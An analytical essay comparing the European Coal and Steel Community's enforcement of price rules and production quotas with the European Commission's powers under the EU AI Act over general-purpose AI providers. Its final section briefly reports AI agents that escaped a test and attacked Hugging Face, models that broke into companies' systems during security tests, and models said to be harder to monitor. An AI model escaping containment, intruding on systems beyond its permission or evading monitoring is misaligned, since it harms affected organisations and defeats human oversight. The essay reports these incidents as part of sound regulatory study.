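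Under the Modena judgment, a firm that had given a discount also could not defend it by finding a lower price in a competitor's list afterwards and claiming to have matched it. The Court held that matching a competitor's price, known as alignment, was an exception to the rule of published prices, and that firms could not use it after the event to deprive the rule of all effect.

The Court repeated in *De Wendel and Cie SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1968) that steel firms had to publish all their prices and every later change. A seller that charged different prices also had to prove that the transactions were not comparable. This helped the High Authority's successor, because the seller knew far more about its own customers than any inspector did.

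All three fined companies were Italian, but this is weak evidence that the High Authority treated Italian firms more harshly, because a firm that paid its fine without suing would not appear in the Court's judgments. The cases count against the strongest version of Diebold's criticism, because they show that the High Authority could pursue a single company through a hearing and an appeal. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Alter and Steinberg find that firms went on selling steel at prices different from those they advertised.

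## Governments and the production quotas: refusal in 1959, use in the 1980s

The High Authority could fine a steelworks for secretly cutting its prices, but it could not fine a government that distorted those same prices. Governments could also block some measures against firms through their seats in the Council. In 1959 the Council refused to let the High Authority limit how much coal each mine sold, but in 1980, under the same treaty article, it let the High Authority's successor, the Commission, limit how much steel each firm made.

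### What governments owed

Under Article 86 (CVCE text), each government promised to take "all general and specific measures" needed to meet its obligations under the institutions' decisions and recommendations, and to do nothing incompatible with the common market. Article 67 also required governments to tell the High Authority about any national measure that might noticeably affect competition in coal and steel.

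Article 88 set out the procedure against a government that broke its treaty obligations. The High Authority had to hear the government before recording the breach, and the government then had two months to appeal to the Court. If the government lost its appeal or missed the deadline for correcting the breach, the High Authority could ask the Council for permission to act. It could then withhold money it owed the government, or use measures the treaty normally banned, such as import duties, and authorise other governments to use them too. If France had subsidised its steelworks, for example, West Germany might have received permission to put a duty on French steel.

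Neither remedy was very threatening. Withholding money worked only if the High Authority owed the government a worthwhile sum, and a new duty would have restored the kind of barrier the Community was meant to remove. Each remedy needed a two-thirds majority, which meant four of the six ministers. Article 88 did not exclude the accused government from the vote, so it could block either remedy with the support of two others. If the measures failed, the High Authority could only take the matter back to the Council.

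### Price control, cheap credit and the miners' bonus

French price control shows how a government could weaken a rule aimed at firms. Alter and Steinberg find that France kept controlling domestic steel prices, in breach of the treaty, although French steel users wanted open markets and cheaper steel. The rule on price lists depended on each firm choosing its own prices. Suppose a mill would have charged 100, but the ministry held the price at 90. The mill could publish 90 and charge every customer 90, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with its invoices.

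The French government combined this control with cheap credit for investment in regions it wanted to develop. As a result, steel cost more in some parts of France than in neighbouring countries, and less in other parts than it might have in a single European market. Fining the mills would not have changed this, because they were following their published price lists. The High Authority would have had to proceed against France.

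The dispute over the German miners' bonus, which the Court ruled unlawful in 1961, shows how slow such disputes could be even when the government lost. The High Authority had defended the German position in court. According to Carret, it argued that removing the bonus's harmful effect on the common market was enough, whatever form the payment took. It also disputed that the bonus was a subsidy, describing it as a mark of special consideration for miners.

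The judges defined a subsidy as support for a firm other than its customers' payments for its goods or services. Suppose a mine had to offer 20 marks a shift to keep a man underground, and the state paid 2 of them. The mine's coal would look cheaper to produce than it was, and a Dutch mine that paid its whole wage bill would lose sales to it. According to Alter and Steinberg, Germany repealed the bonus only in 1964, after years of prodding from the High Authority. By then, competitors had faced the subsidy for about eight years, including three after the judgment.

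Governments and firms often wanted the same thing. In 1958 the High Authority told France and West Germany to remove most of their special railway rates for coal and steel. German firms sued, with the support of six of the country's federal states. They argued that a common market in two industries did not stop a government from looking after its own economy. The Court dismissed the cases in May 1960.

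### How production quotas worked

Governments used price controls and subsidies to get around the High Authority's powers, but Article 58, on production quotas, gave them a direct veto. The article applied when demand had fallen, the High Authority judged that there was a manifest crisis, and indirect methods, such as intervening on prices or asking governments to adjust public purchases, were not enough. If the High Authority did nothing, a government could ask the Council to order quotas, but the ministers had to agree unanimously.

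The treaty let the High Authority limit output in two ways. It could give each firm a maximum tonnage and fine it for producing more, or it could set a reference level and charge firms a levy on every tonne above it. The levy money went to firms whose output had fallen below the expected level, mainly to help them save jobs.

Production limits on Community mines would achieve little if foreign coal replaced the lost output. Article 74 therefore let the High Authority recommend limits on imports that were seriously harming Community producers, but only under the conditions of Article 58. Governments could adopt import limits on their own, but the High Authority needed the Council's agreement for a common set of limits, as it did for quotas.

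Quotas were much easier to end than to start. If one government proposed ending them, they lapsed unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them. On a Council of six, a majority meant four votes, so any three governments could end the quotas. If the High Authority proposed ending them, only a unanimous Council could prevent it.

### The coal plan of 1959

By the late 1950s the Community had too much coal. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) attributes the glut to oil, gas and American coal, which had become cheaper to ship across the Atlantic. TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits*, written during the crisis, put the surplus at more than 14 million tons in the Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium. Ruhr mining companies had laid off 20,000 miners.

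On 18 April 1959 the High Authority sent the Council a plan to limit both imports and production. The ECSC High Authority's *Programme d'action sur le marché charbonnier transmis par la Haute Autorité* (1959) estimated that the Community would need about 258 million tonnes of coal that year. Expected production was 242 million tonnes. If imports stayed at their 1958 level of nearly 32 million, about 16 million tonnes would have no buyer. The plan limited each country's imports to its 1954 figure plus 25 percent, with a small adjustment for Germany. The High Authority chose 1954 because total demand that year had been similar and imports had matched what was needed.

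The figures below are in thousands of tonnes. The output forecasts come from the revised plan of May, and the German forecast includes the Saar.

| Country | Imports in 1958 | Proposed yearly limit | Change | Expected output in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 12,887 | 4,850 | −62% | 146,500 |
| France | 4,893 | 2,775 | −43% | 58,300 |
| Italy | 7,538 | 6,050 | −20% | 800 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 2,319 | 1,065 | −54% | 25,000 |
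| Netherlands | 4,000 | 2,660 | −34% | 11,800 |
| Community | 31,637 | 17,400 | −45% | 242,400 |

The April plan used a levy to limit production. Each mining company's reference level was the average of its production and its sales in 1958. A company that sold more than that from current production would pay 1 dollar a tonne on the first 1 percent of the excess, 2 dollars on the next, and so on up to 5 dollars. It would also pay 5 dollars a tonne for adding more than a small amount to its stocks. The scheme was to last twelve months.

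The High Authority revised this after governments objected. Its *Propositions de mise en oeuvre des articles 58, 74 et 95* of 11 May 1959 halved the period to six months and let companies add to their stocks without charge, unless the High Authority was subsidising the storage. It limited only sales, with a flat fine of 5 dollars for each tonne over the ceiling. If one company sold too much and another too little, they could ask to offset the excess against the shortfall.

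A company with a ceiling of 1 million tonnes that sold 1.03 million would have paid 60,000 dollars under the April levy. The May fine would have cost it 150,000 dollars if no other company had room left under its ceiling. The new plan was therefore harder on extra sales, but it no longer penalised a mine for keeping its men at work and stockpiling the coal.

The May ceilings were also fairly generous, since their total would have roughly equalled what the High Authority already expected the mines to produce. It meant to divide each coalfield's forecast output among its companies, taking account of their workforce, productivity, plant and sales prospects. Most of the adjustment would have come from cutting imports by almost half. But companies would still have had to keep to a limit set by the High Authority in Luxembourg, and several ministers objected to that in principle.

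### The vote

The ministers voted on 14 May 1959. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, reported in Le Monde that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg supported the plan, while France, West Germany and Italy opposed it. Alter and Steinberg also describe a three-three split, but they rely on the same report. CVCE later stated that all six governments rejected the plan, which conflicts with both accounts.

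Only France and West Germany counted as large producers under Article 28. The plan needed either four votes, including one of theirs, or, after a second reading, three votes, including both of theirs. The table shows what the result would have been with other combinations of votes.

| Governments in favour | Votes | Large producers in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg (the actual vote) | 3 | 0 | Fails |
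| The same three and Italy | 4 | 0 | Fails |
| The same three and France | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| The same three and West Germany | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| Belgium, Netherlands and France | 3 | 1 | Fails |
| Belgium, France and West Germany | 3 | 2 | Passes after a second reading |

The High Authority therefore needed to persuade either France or West Germany, as Italy alone would not have helped. If only one of the large producers changed sides, it also needed Luxembourg. Luxembourg's minister at first gave only conditional support. According to Laybourn, he took a firm position only after Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who was chairing, had asked him repeatedly.

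The voting rule gave most weight to the countries whose companies would have had to obey the quotas. Mines in the three opposing states were expected to produce about 85 percent of the Community's coal, almost all of it in Germany and France, and the three supporters accounted for the rest. If small producers could have imposed quotas on large ones, the German and French governments would have had to help enforce limits that they had voted against.

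### Why governments disagreed

Belgium wanted help most urgently. Its southern coalfields had old, expensive mines, and TIME reported that the Belgians had largely ignored requests to modernise them and close the worst. Belgium's minister warned his colleagues that without a solution, his country would close off its coal market from the rest of the Community. Luxembourg had more mixed interests. It had no coal output in the High Authority's forecasts, and TIME reported that it and Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal.

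Jeanneney told reporters that most ministers did not think the crisis was widespread and expected it to ease soon. They also thought that quotas would hold back companies' development, and that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms. He denied that the Council was trying to take away the High Authority's powers under Article 58. In his view, the Council had only refused to authorise a plan with too much state direction.

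France had another reason to refuse. Its government feared that restricting French mines to help Belgian ones would amount to "exporting unemployment into France", as TIME quotes it, and hinted that it might not obey such an order. TIME also reports that Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's economics minister, preferred import duties and taxes on competing fuels. His government already charged 20 marks a tonne on coal imports above a duty-free allowance, so it could protect the Ruhr without accepting a limit on the region's output. Italy had hardly any coal to protect, and under the plan its buyers would have got less American coal and more of their neighbours' expensive coal.

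Jeanneney was wrong about the market. CVCE's overview shows that coal consumption in the Community kept falling until 1970. But the decline also counts against the High Authority's plan, because six months of quotas could not have saved mines that were permanently losing customers to oil. The plan would have given governments time to close mines gradually, though they had shown little sign of using such time well.

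After the vote, the ministers accepted a smaller package for Belgium. It increased the money for miners on short time from 2 million to 5 million dollars, enough to add a fifth of their previous wages to their benefits until September. The Belgian government could subsidise lower coal prices, under closer supervision by the High Authority. The High Authority would also pay part of the labour costs while mines closed in stages. These measures helped Belgian mines without requiring German or French mines to sell less.

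The High Authority could still have set a minimum price for Community coal without the Council's consent. But that would have made American coal and oil look even cheaper, and the High Authority could not limit those imports without the governments.

The High Authority did act alone in one later dispute, in 1963, when the governments disagreed about how much to protect the Community's steel from cheap imports. It issued binding recommendations that they charge duties of at least 9 percent. According to CVCE, the French government deplored this use of supranational powers. After 1963, firms brought fewer disputes to the Court, which heard an average of 5.5 coal and steel cases a year from 1964 to 1969, down from 31 a year from 1958 to 1963. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority was perhaps no longer making much policy worth contesting.

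### Voluntary limits on steel

The next chance to use quotas came with the worldwide steel crisis that began in 1974. Energy prices had risen, demand had fallen, and developing countries had built their own steelworks. Within a year, steel prices in the Community had fallen by 40 percent and export prices by half. Firms kept producing because each extra tonne could still earn more than it cost to make, even though it pushed prices down for all of them.

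France asked for a declaration of manifest crisis in 1975 but did not get one. West Germany opposed strong intervention, so in 1976 the Commission mainly monitored the market, hoping that demand would recover. In December 1976 it announced a common steel policy, described in the editorial note to the European Commission's *EEC Commission Decision no. 962/77/ECSC* (1977). The Commission would publish regular forecasts, take a negative view of investments that threatened to create excess capacity, and discuss future capacity with the industry.

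Someone had to divide the voluntary limits among firms. The major producers formed an association, Eurofer, in 1976. Membership was voluntary, but the Commission agreed to negotiate production shares only through Eurofer, which gave firms a reason to join. Monnet's successors were now asking steelmakers to share out the market among themselves, although he had wanted to eliminate cartels from the industry.

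From May 1977 the Commission also set compulsory minimum prices for certain concrete reinforcement bars. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, developed these measures into a broader plan that included import barriers, minimum prices, voluntary production limits, aid for firms that reduced capacity, and a requirement that firms supply forecasts of their output and employment.

Small steelmakers around Brescia in northern Italy had little reason to cooperate. They melted scrap in electric furnaces and made simple products for nearby customers, and they were doing well while the large integrated works lost money. A minimum price high enough to help a large works in Lorraine or the Ruhr took away the small mills' main advantage. Some of these mills, and some French and German firms, gave hidden rebates or delivered more steel than ordered and pretended it was an accident.

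Mills could get around a minimum price by delivering more steel than they invoiced. If the minimum was 100 a tonne, a mill could invoice a builder for 1,000 tonnes at 100 and send 1,100. The builder paid about 91 a tonne, but the invoice and the bank transfer both showed the legal price. To detect this, an inspector would have had to compare the invoice with the weight of the delivery or with the mill's output.

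The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules, whereas the High Authority had changed the rules instead of enforcing them during the recession of 1953. But a fine deterred a firm only if it exceeded what the firm gained by cheating. If the Commission took only a tenth of the undercut amount, as in the case mentioned earlier, a mill that won an order by charging 9 too little per tonne would pay a fine of 0.90 per tonne and would probably undercut again.

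### The quotas of 1980

In 1980 the United States accused European firms of selling steel there at unfairly low prices. Exports to America fell, car makers used less steel, and another price war broke out in Europe. Producers had been discussing voluntary cuts in output, and a British minister told the House of Commons in January 1981 that most were willing to accept them (Hansard, 1981). But some, mainly German and Italian, were reluctant, and the firms no longer trusted one another.

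On 6 October 1980, the Commission asked for the Council's consent to compulsory quotas (European Commission, *Steel. Request for the Council's assent to the establishment of a system*, 1980). The ministers agreed in principle on 30 October, and the Official Journal published the quota decision, No 2794/80, the next day. Alter and Steinberg date the vote to 1981, which must be a mistake, since the Commission was already sending firms their quotas on 1 November 1980.

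The quotas eventually covered about 80 percent of steel products. Butler (1980), a British minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the Commission would allocate them to firms rather than member states, taking a fixed percentage off each firm's output in earlier years. The Community was to make 14.2 percent less crude steel in the last quarter of 1980 than a year earlier.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's reference output for the quarter was 100,000 tonnes and the full 14.2 percent cut applied to it. Its quota would be 85,800 tonnes, so if it made 90,000, it would exceed the quota by 4,200 tonnes. At 300 dollars a tonne, the maximum fine would be 1.26 million dollars, the full value of the extra steel. If each extra tonne cost 240 dollars to make, the firm would gain 252,000 dollars by exceeding its quota, and a fine of one fifth of the maximum would remove that gain.

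A firm's quota depended on which years the Commission used as the reference. Suppose two firms each made 100,000 tonnes a quarter before the crisis. One obeys the voluntary limits and cuts to 90,000, while the other ignores them. If the Commission uses recent output as the reference, the obedient firm gets a quota of 77,220 tonnes and the firm that ignored the limits gets 85,800. Firms that expect quotas therefore have a reason to avoid voluntary cuts. Using older figures solves this problem but penalises a firm that has since grown.

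The European Commission recruited inspectors to check the firms' production returns. A separate Commission decision listed the records that steelworks had to make available for both the quotas and the production levy. These included records of each cast of steel, daily production by machine and shift, the workforce log, stock movements, and invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas, fuel oil and oxygen. A manager who wanted to hide a batch of steel now had to falsify several of these records and keep them consistent.

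Firms soon challenged the system in court. Krupp Stahl, a large German steelmaker, brought two cases. Another challenge came from a maker of crude steel and light sections, whose reference output and quotas the Commission had fixed in a decision addressed to that firm alone. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (Reischl, 1981) advised the Court on that firm's case on 29 October 1981. The disputed quota covered the last three months of 1980, so the firm had either kept to it or broken it long before the judges could decide. A firm that won so late might get its fine cancelled or claim damages, but it could not recover lost production.

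The European Commission extended the quotas in June 1982 with *Commission Decision No 1696/82/ECSC* (1982), and again a year later with *Commission Decision No 1809/83/ECSC* (1983). It was still amending the rules in August 1984, with *Decision No 2289/84/ECSC* (1984).

### Why governments agreed this time

By 1980 governments had tried the alternatives to quotas. They had spent heavily on their steel industries since the mid-1970s and still had too much capacity, partly because their own firms kept producing. Ministers could say in 1959 that the market would soon improve, but by 1980, six years into the steel crisis, few still believed that demand would return to its old level. Alter and Steinberg find that governments by then agreed that the Community had to cut steel production permanently.

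Quotas also solved a problem that no government could solve alone. A British steelworks that cut its output would raise prices slightly for every producer, while losing the sales itself. It might accept a cut if it knew German and Italian firms would do the same, but by 1980 the firms doubted one another's promises. The British government said it would have preferred an effective voluntary system, but it supported compulsory quotas because it no longer thought such a system possible. The state-owned British Steel Corporation, the independent producers and the unions backed the government. The 1959 coal plan had no such support from the countries that produced most of the coal.

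Governments also benefited politically. Closing a steelworks could destroy a town's economy, and ministers could now blame closures on unelected officials in Brussels. The Commission could also negotiate with the United States for all the member states when American producers complained about European steel.

Alter and Steinberg add that the treaty's expiry date made extraordinary powers easier to grant, since the Commission could not keep them for ever. This is probably the weakest of their explanations, because in 1980 the treaty still had almost 22 years to run. The need to renew the quotas and the rule that let a single government propose ending them protected governments better.

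West Germany at first opposed compulsory quotas because it objected to central control of the economy, as it had in 1959. This time the other eight governments were all against it. It gave way in return for rules to phase out state aid to steel. This was a sensible bargain for German firms, which complained of subsidised competitors, but its value depended on whether France and Italy would obey the new rules.

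### What ended the steel crisis

The new rules did not stop the subsidies. While the Community was limiting state aid, France nationalised its steel industry to rescue it, and Italy put large sums into the steel companies of IRI, its state holding group. Firms also kept breaking the price and quota rules. Alter and Steinberg doubt that declaring a manifest crisis made much political difference, because governments continued to rescue their own companies.

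The economist Kent Jones argued in 1986 that firms stopped cheating on prices only when raw materials became so expensive that a firm's most profitable price was close to the official one. Suppose the minimum price is 100 a tonne and a small mill can make steel for 75. It can undercut its rivals by selling at 90 and still earn 15 a tonne. If dearer scrap raises its costs to 92, selling at 90 loses money, so the mill obeys the minimum price because of its costs rather than for fear of a fine.

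Jones's argument explains the end of hidden discounts better than the end of the crisis. Even if every firm had charged the right price, Europe would still have had too many steelworks. Quotas did not remove this surplus either, because a works that ran at 80 percent of capacity under a quota could return to full production when the quota ended. The surplus disappeared only as firms closed plants, partly with public money that the Community allowed in return for cuts in capacity.

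Subsidies therefore had opposite effects depending on their conditions. A loan that covered a mill's losses preserved the surplus, while a payment for closing the mill and retraining its workers reduced it. The same government might offer both. By the mid-1980s, according to Alter and Steinberg, the intervention had helped shut down integrated works and build up small electric mills. Governments treated it as the last large rescue of the industry and combined it with plans to privatise steel firms. Most of the intervention ended in 1986.

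The quotas probably helped by keeping prices from collapsing while this happened. They may also have slowed the process, since a works that closed gave up a guaranteed share of the market. It is hard to know which effect was larger without comparing similar firms with and without quotas. The evidence that closures and raw material prices mattered is stronger than the evidence that fines or quotas ended the crisis.

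When steel fell into recession again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to intervene. Most governments had turned against this kind of market control, and they refused.

### How historians judge the Community

Ernst Haas was the most optimistic, concluding in 1958 that "political integration is taking place". He pointed to the High Authority's influence, the growing trade in coal and steel between the six countries, and the new European associations of firms and workers. He expected these groups to defend the Community as they came to depend on it. In the coal vote a year later, the largest countries rejected the High Authority's plan.

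Some of what Haas expected happened in the 1980s. A European association of steel producers bargained with the Commission over prices and output, and workers benefited from Community policies on jobs. But as Alter and Steinberg point out, the firms that asked for help in the 1990s wanted public support more than European government. Their loyalties had not changed as Haas had predicted.

John Gillingham, a historian of the coal and steel industries, concluded in 1991 that the Community's economic impact had been "slight". He found that it had neither reformed business practices nor moved control of economic policy away from the states. His book covers 1945 to 1955, so it is better evidence about the High Authority's early price and cartel policies than about the steel quotas. But Gillingham credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest between countries to dominate heavy industry. That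 was the result Schuman had wanted most, and it would not appear in figures for steel prices or output.

Alter and Steinberg extend the criticism to the whole fifty years. They argue that governments used the Community when enough of them wanted a common response and ignored it otherwise. They also doubt that Europe's steel industry would have looked very different without it, even after the 1980s. The two votes on quotas support the first claim well, but the second is more speculative because nobody knows how much governments would have subsidised their firms and blocked one another's steel if they had dealt with the surplus separately.

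The High Authority was sometimes stronger than it is usually portrayed. *The Ruhr's mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority* (Czierpka, 2019) shows that the Authority broke up the Ruhr mines' traditional system of selling coal together, although the German government supported the mines. Ruhr mining was one of the Community's most powerful industries, and Germany was its largest coal producer. The High Authority needed the Council's consent to impose quotas, but not to act against a cartel.

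Kaiser looks for the Community's influence more in methods of government than in the market. He argues that the High Authority's struggle for independence clashed with the industry's habit of close cross-border cooperation, and that the two eventually merged into a way of governing that the European Union inherited. The Commission's dealings with Eurofer fit this description. He also cites the main inside account of the High Authority, which Dirk Spierenburg, a former member, published with the historian Raymond Poidevin in 1994. Spierenburg knew the negotiations at first hand, so the book is valuable on what the members were trying to do, but he was also writing about his own record.

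## Direct powers over AI developers: EU law and international proposals

The European Commission lost its powers over mines and steelworks when the coal and steel treaty expired in 2002. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, has given it comparable powers over companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A regulation binds companies directly, so the Commission can send its demands straight to OpenAI or Anthropic.

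The Act calls these companies providers. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the content it used to train them. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may carry "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. According to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express, the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers.

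### Information, tests and orders

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider must reply and may do so through lawyers, but it remains responsible for what they send.

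Article 91 is narrower than the High Authority's power to demand data because it concerns only compliance with the Act. To ask how many data centres a developer planned to build, the Commission would apparently have to connect the question to one of the developer's duties.

The Commission may also test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of national representatives. It may then test the model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The first ground resembles the limit on inspections that Advocate General Roemer proposed in the Brescia case. The second is wider because the AI Office does not have to suspect the provider of breaking any rule.

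The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows much deeper access than a chatbot's users have, because typing questions reveals little about how the model works inside. The Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests, because a developer that could read the test questions might train its next version to pass them.

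The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline, so it must be more precise than the High Authority's order at Brescia. But none of these AI Act articles lets officials enter a developer's offices and examine its files, as the High Authority's inspectors could.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers in the previous twelve months. That could count against some of the people who know these models best. The provider may object in writing to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

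*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider meet its documentation duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found by an evaluation, or restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The High Authority had no power quite like a recall, and the closest was its power to set production quotas.

A recall takes the model away from customers, while the developer can keep using it in its own laboratory. The Commission might try to stop that use as a way of reducing a systemic risk, but it would first need an evaluation that gave it serious and substantiated concern.

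In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this if a breach seems likely on the initial evidence and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These interim measures appear in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted itself, and not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act. A provider might therefore argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the Act did not grant. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's sale.

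Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Commission's powers are designed to escalate in sequence. The Commission will probably normally proceed this way, but the AI Act does not always require it. The AI Office may evaluate a model for systemic risk without first finding the provider's answers inadequate, and Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a model is withdrawn.

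### The size of a fine

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This ceiling applies whether the provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a measure under Article 93, or refuses access to a model.

| Provider's worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Largest fine |
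|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The fixed sum sets the maximum fine for providers with an annual turnover below €500 million. The smallest provider in the table could be fined up to 15 percent of its annual turnover, five times the maximum percentage for the largest provider.

The Act's ceiling counts all of a provider's sales, whereas the High Authority's turnover-based ceilings counted only sales of coal and steel. If the provider with €20 billion in turnover earned €2 billion of it from AI and the rest from advertising, counting only AI sales would reduce the largest fine from €600 million to €60 million. Article 101 does not mention parent companies, so a laboratory that belongs to a larger group might argue that only its own turnover counts.

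Unlike the coal and steel treaty, Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for hiding evidence as for the breach itself. But delay may cost an AI developer less than it cost a steelworks. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" among the amounts the Commission must fix taking into account the gravity of the breach, yet it gives no rate and does not expressly say when the Commission may impose one. Without such payments, a provider that had paid €600 million for refusing access would face no daily charge if it kept refusing, only the risk of another fine.

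Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to act. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

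The table compares these powers with the High Authority's.

| | High Authority | Commission under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Coal and steel producers in the member states, and dealers for the cartel and merger rules | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies |
| Data | Information needed for any of its tasks | Documents and information needed to judge compliance |
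| Inspection | Checks of books on the firm's premises | Tests of the model, with access to code and weights if needed |
| Orders about products | Price limits and, in a crisis, production quotas | Risk reduction, restricted sale, withdrawal or recall |
| Fines | A separate ceiling for each kind of breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Approval of investment | None, but an adverse opinion could bar outside money if a plan needed forbidden aid | None |
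| Consent of governments | Needed for quotas and some other measures | None needed, but the AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation |

The investment row matters because training an advanced model requires a lot of money and computing power. The Commission cannot refuse permission for a data centre or a training run, and Articles 91 to 93 do not even provide for it to give an opinion on one. Governments no longer have the veto they held over steel quotas, but they still influence the procedure, since the Commission had to put its implementing rules to a committee of national representatives.

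### The first requests

The Commission began using its powers by requesting information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

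The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, companies may leave a simple request about certain AI systems (finished products built on a model) unanswered. Article 91 makes no such exception for questions about the models themselves.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty companies received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the total at more than 30. Mondaq reports more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, perhaps because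 it mistook the total for the copyright figure.

The safety questions covered security, the use of outside experts to test models, and monitoring after release. Several incidents that summer had made them urgent. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

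All the companies replied to the August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

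Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her explanation that the developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Steelmakers would rarely have had this problem. A steelmaker that gave a secret discount knew it had done so, and the High Authority's difficulty was getting it to admit this. An AI developer may answer honestly and still leave out an attack that it has not noticed. A larger fine for false answers would not correct that omission, although it might encourage developers to keep better records.

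It is unclear whether the Commission has gone beyond requesting information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission in October as "investigating" the two companies. But on 9 November Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information were always the first step and that the Commission could also open investigations, which suggests that she did not consider one open. On 24 November Uuk's newsletter still described the Commission as gathering information and mentioned no evaluation, order or fine.

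The same newsletter reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell had written to EU leaders, asking that the Commission be ready to use evaluations, market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including how much computing power a developer had used.

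### Models that have not yet gone on sale

A fine over the summer's incidents would probably lead to a dispute about whether the Act applied to them. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

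The official's reading has a practical advantage, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. But a developer running a badly secured test would have no obligations to the Commission until an agent escaped, when it would be too late for a duty to prevent the escape. The lawyers' reading gives developers more certainty but leaves the Commission unable to act on some of the most serious incidents so far.

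Timing may be a further problem. Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the attacks that the two companies disclosed in July. Enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 also begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### International proposals that bind states

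The Commission can issue orders to developers because the EU's member states gave it that power. Most developers of the largest models are American or Chinese, and neither country is a member. Proposals for a body with wider membership differ on whether it would deal with governments or directly with developers.

In 2023 Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether a country's AI rules and its enforcement of them met a common standard. Other countries could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country.

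Suppose a developer in a certified country trains a dangerous model without the required safety tests, and its government does nothing. The organisation can withdraw the country's certificate, and other governments can close their markets, but the organisation does not order the developer to do anything. The developer's competitors at home may also lose export sales, even if they did every test, which gives them a reason to press their government to act.

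In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Coalition members would limit the computing power used for training and check on one another by tracking AI chips. This proposal also works through states, as each government would have to enforce the limits on developers in its own territory.

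A treaty can let international inspectors enter a company's buildings without giving them direct power over the company. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visit nuclear plants under agreements with the states concerned. If a plant's operator turns them away, the agency holds the state responsible. An AI agency on this model could send experts into a data centre but could not fine its owner.

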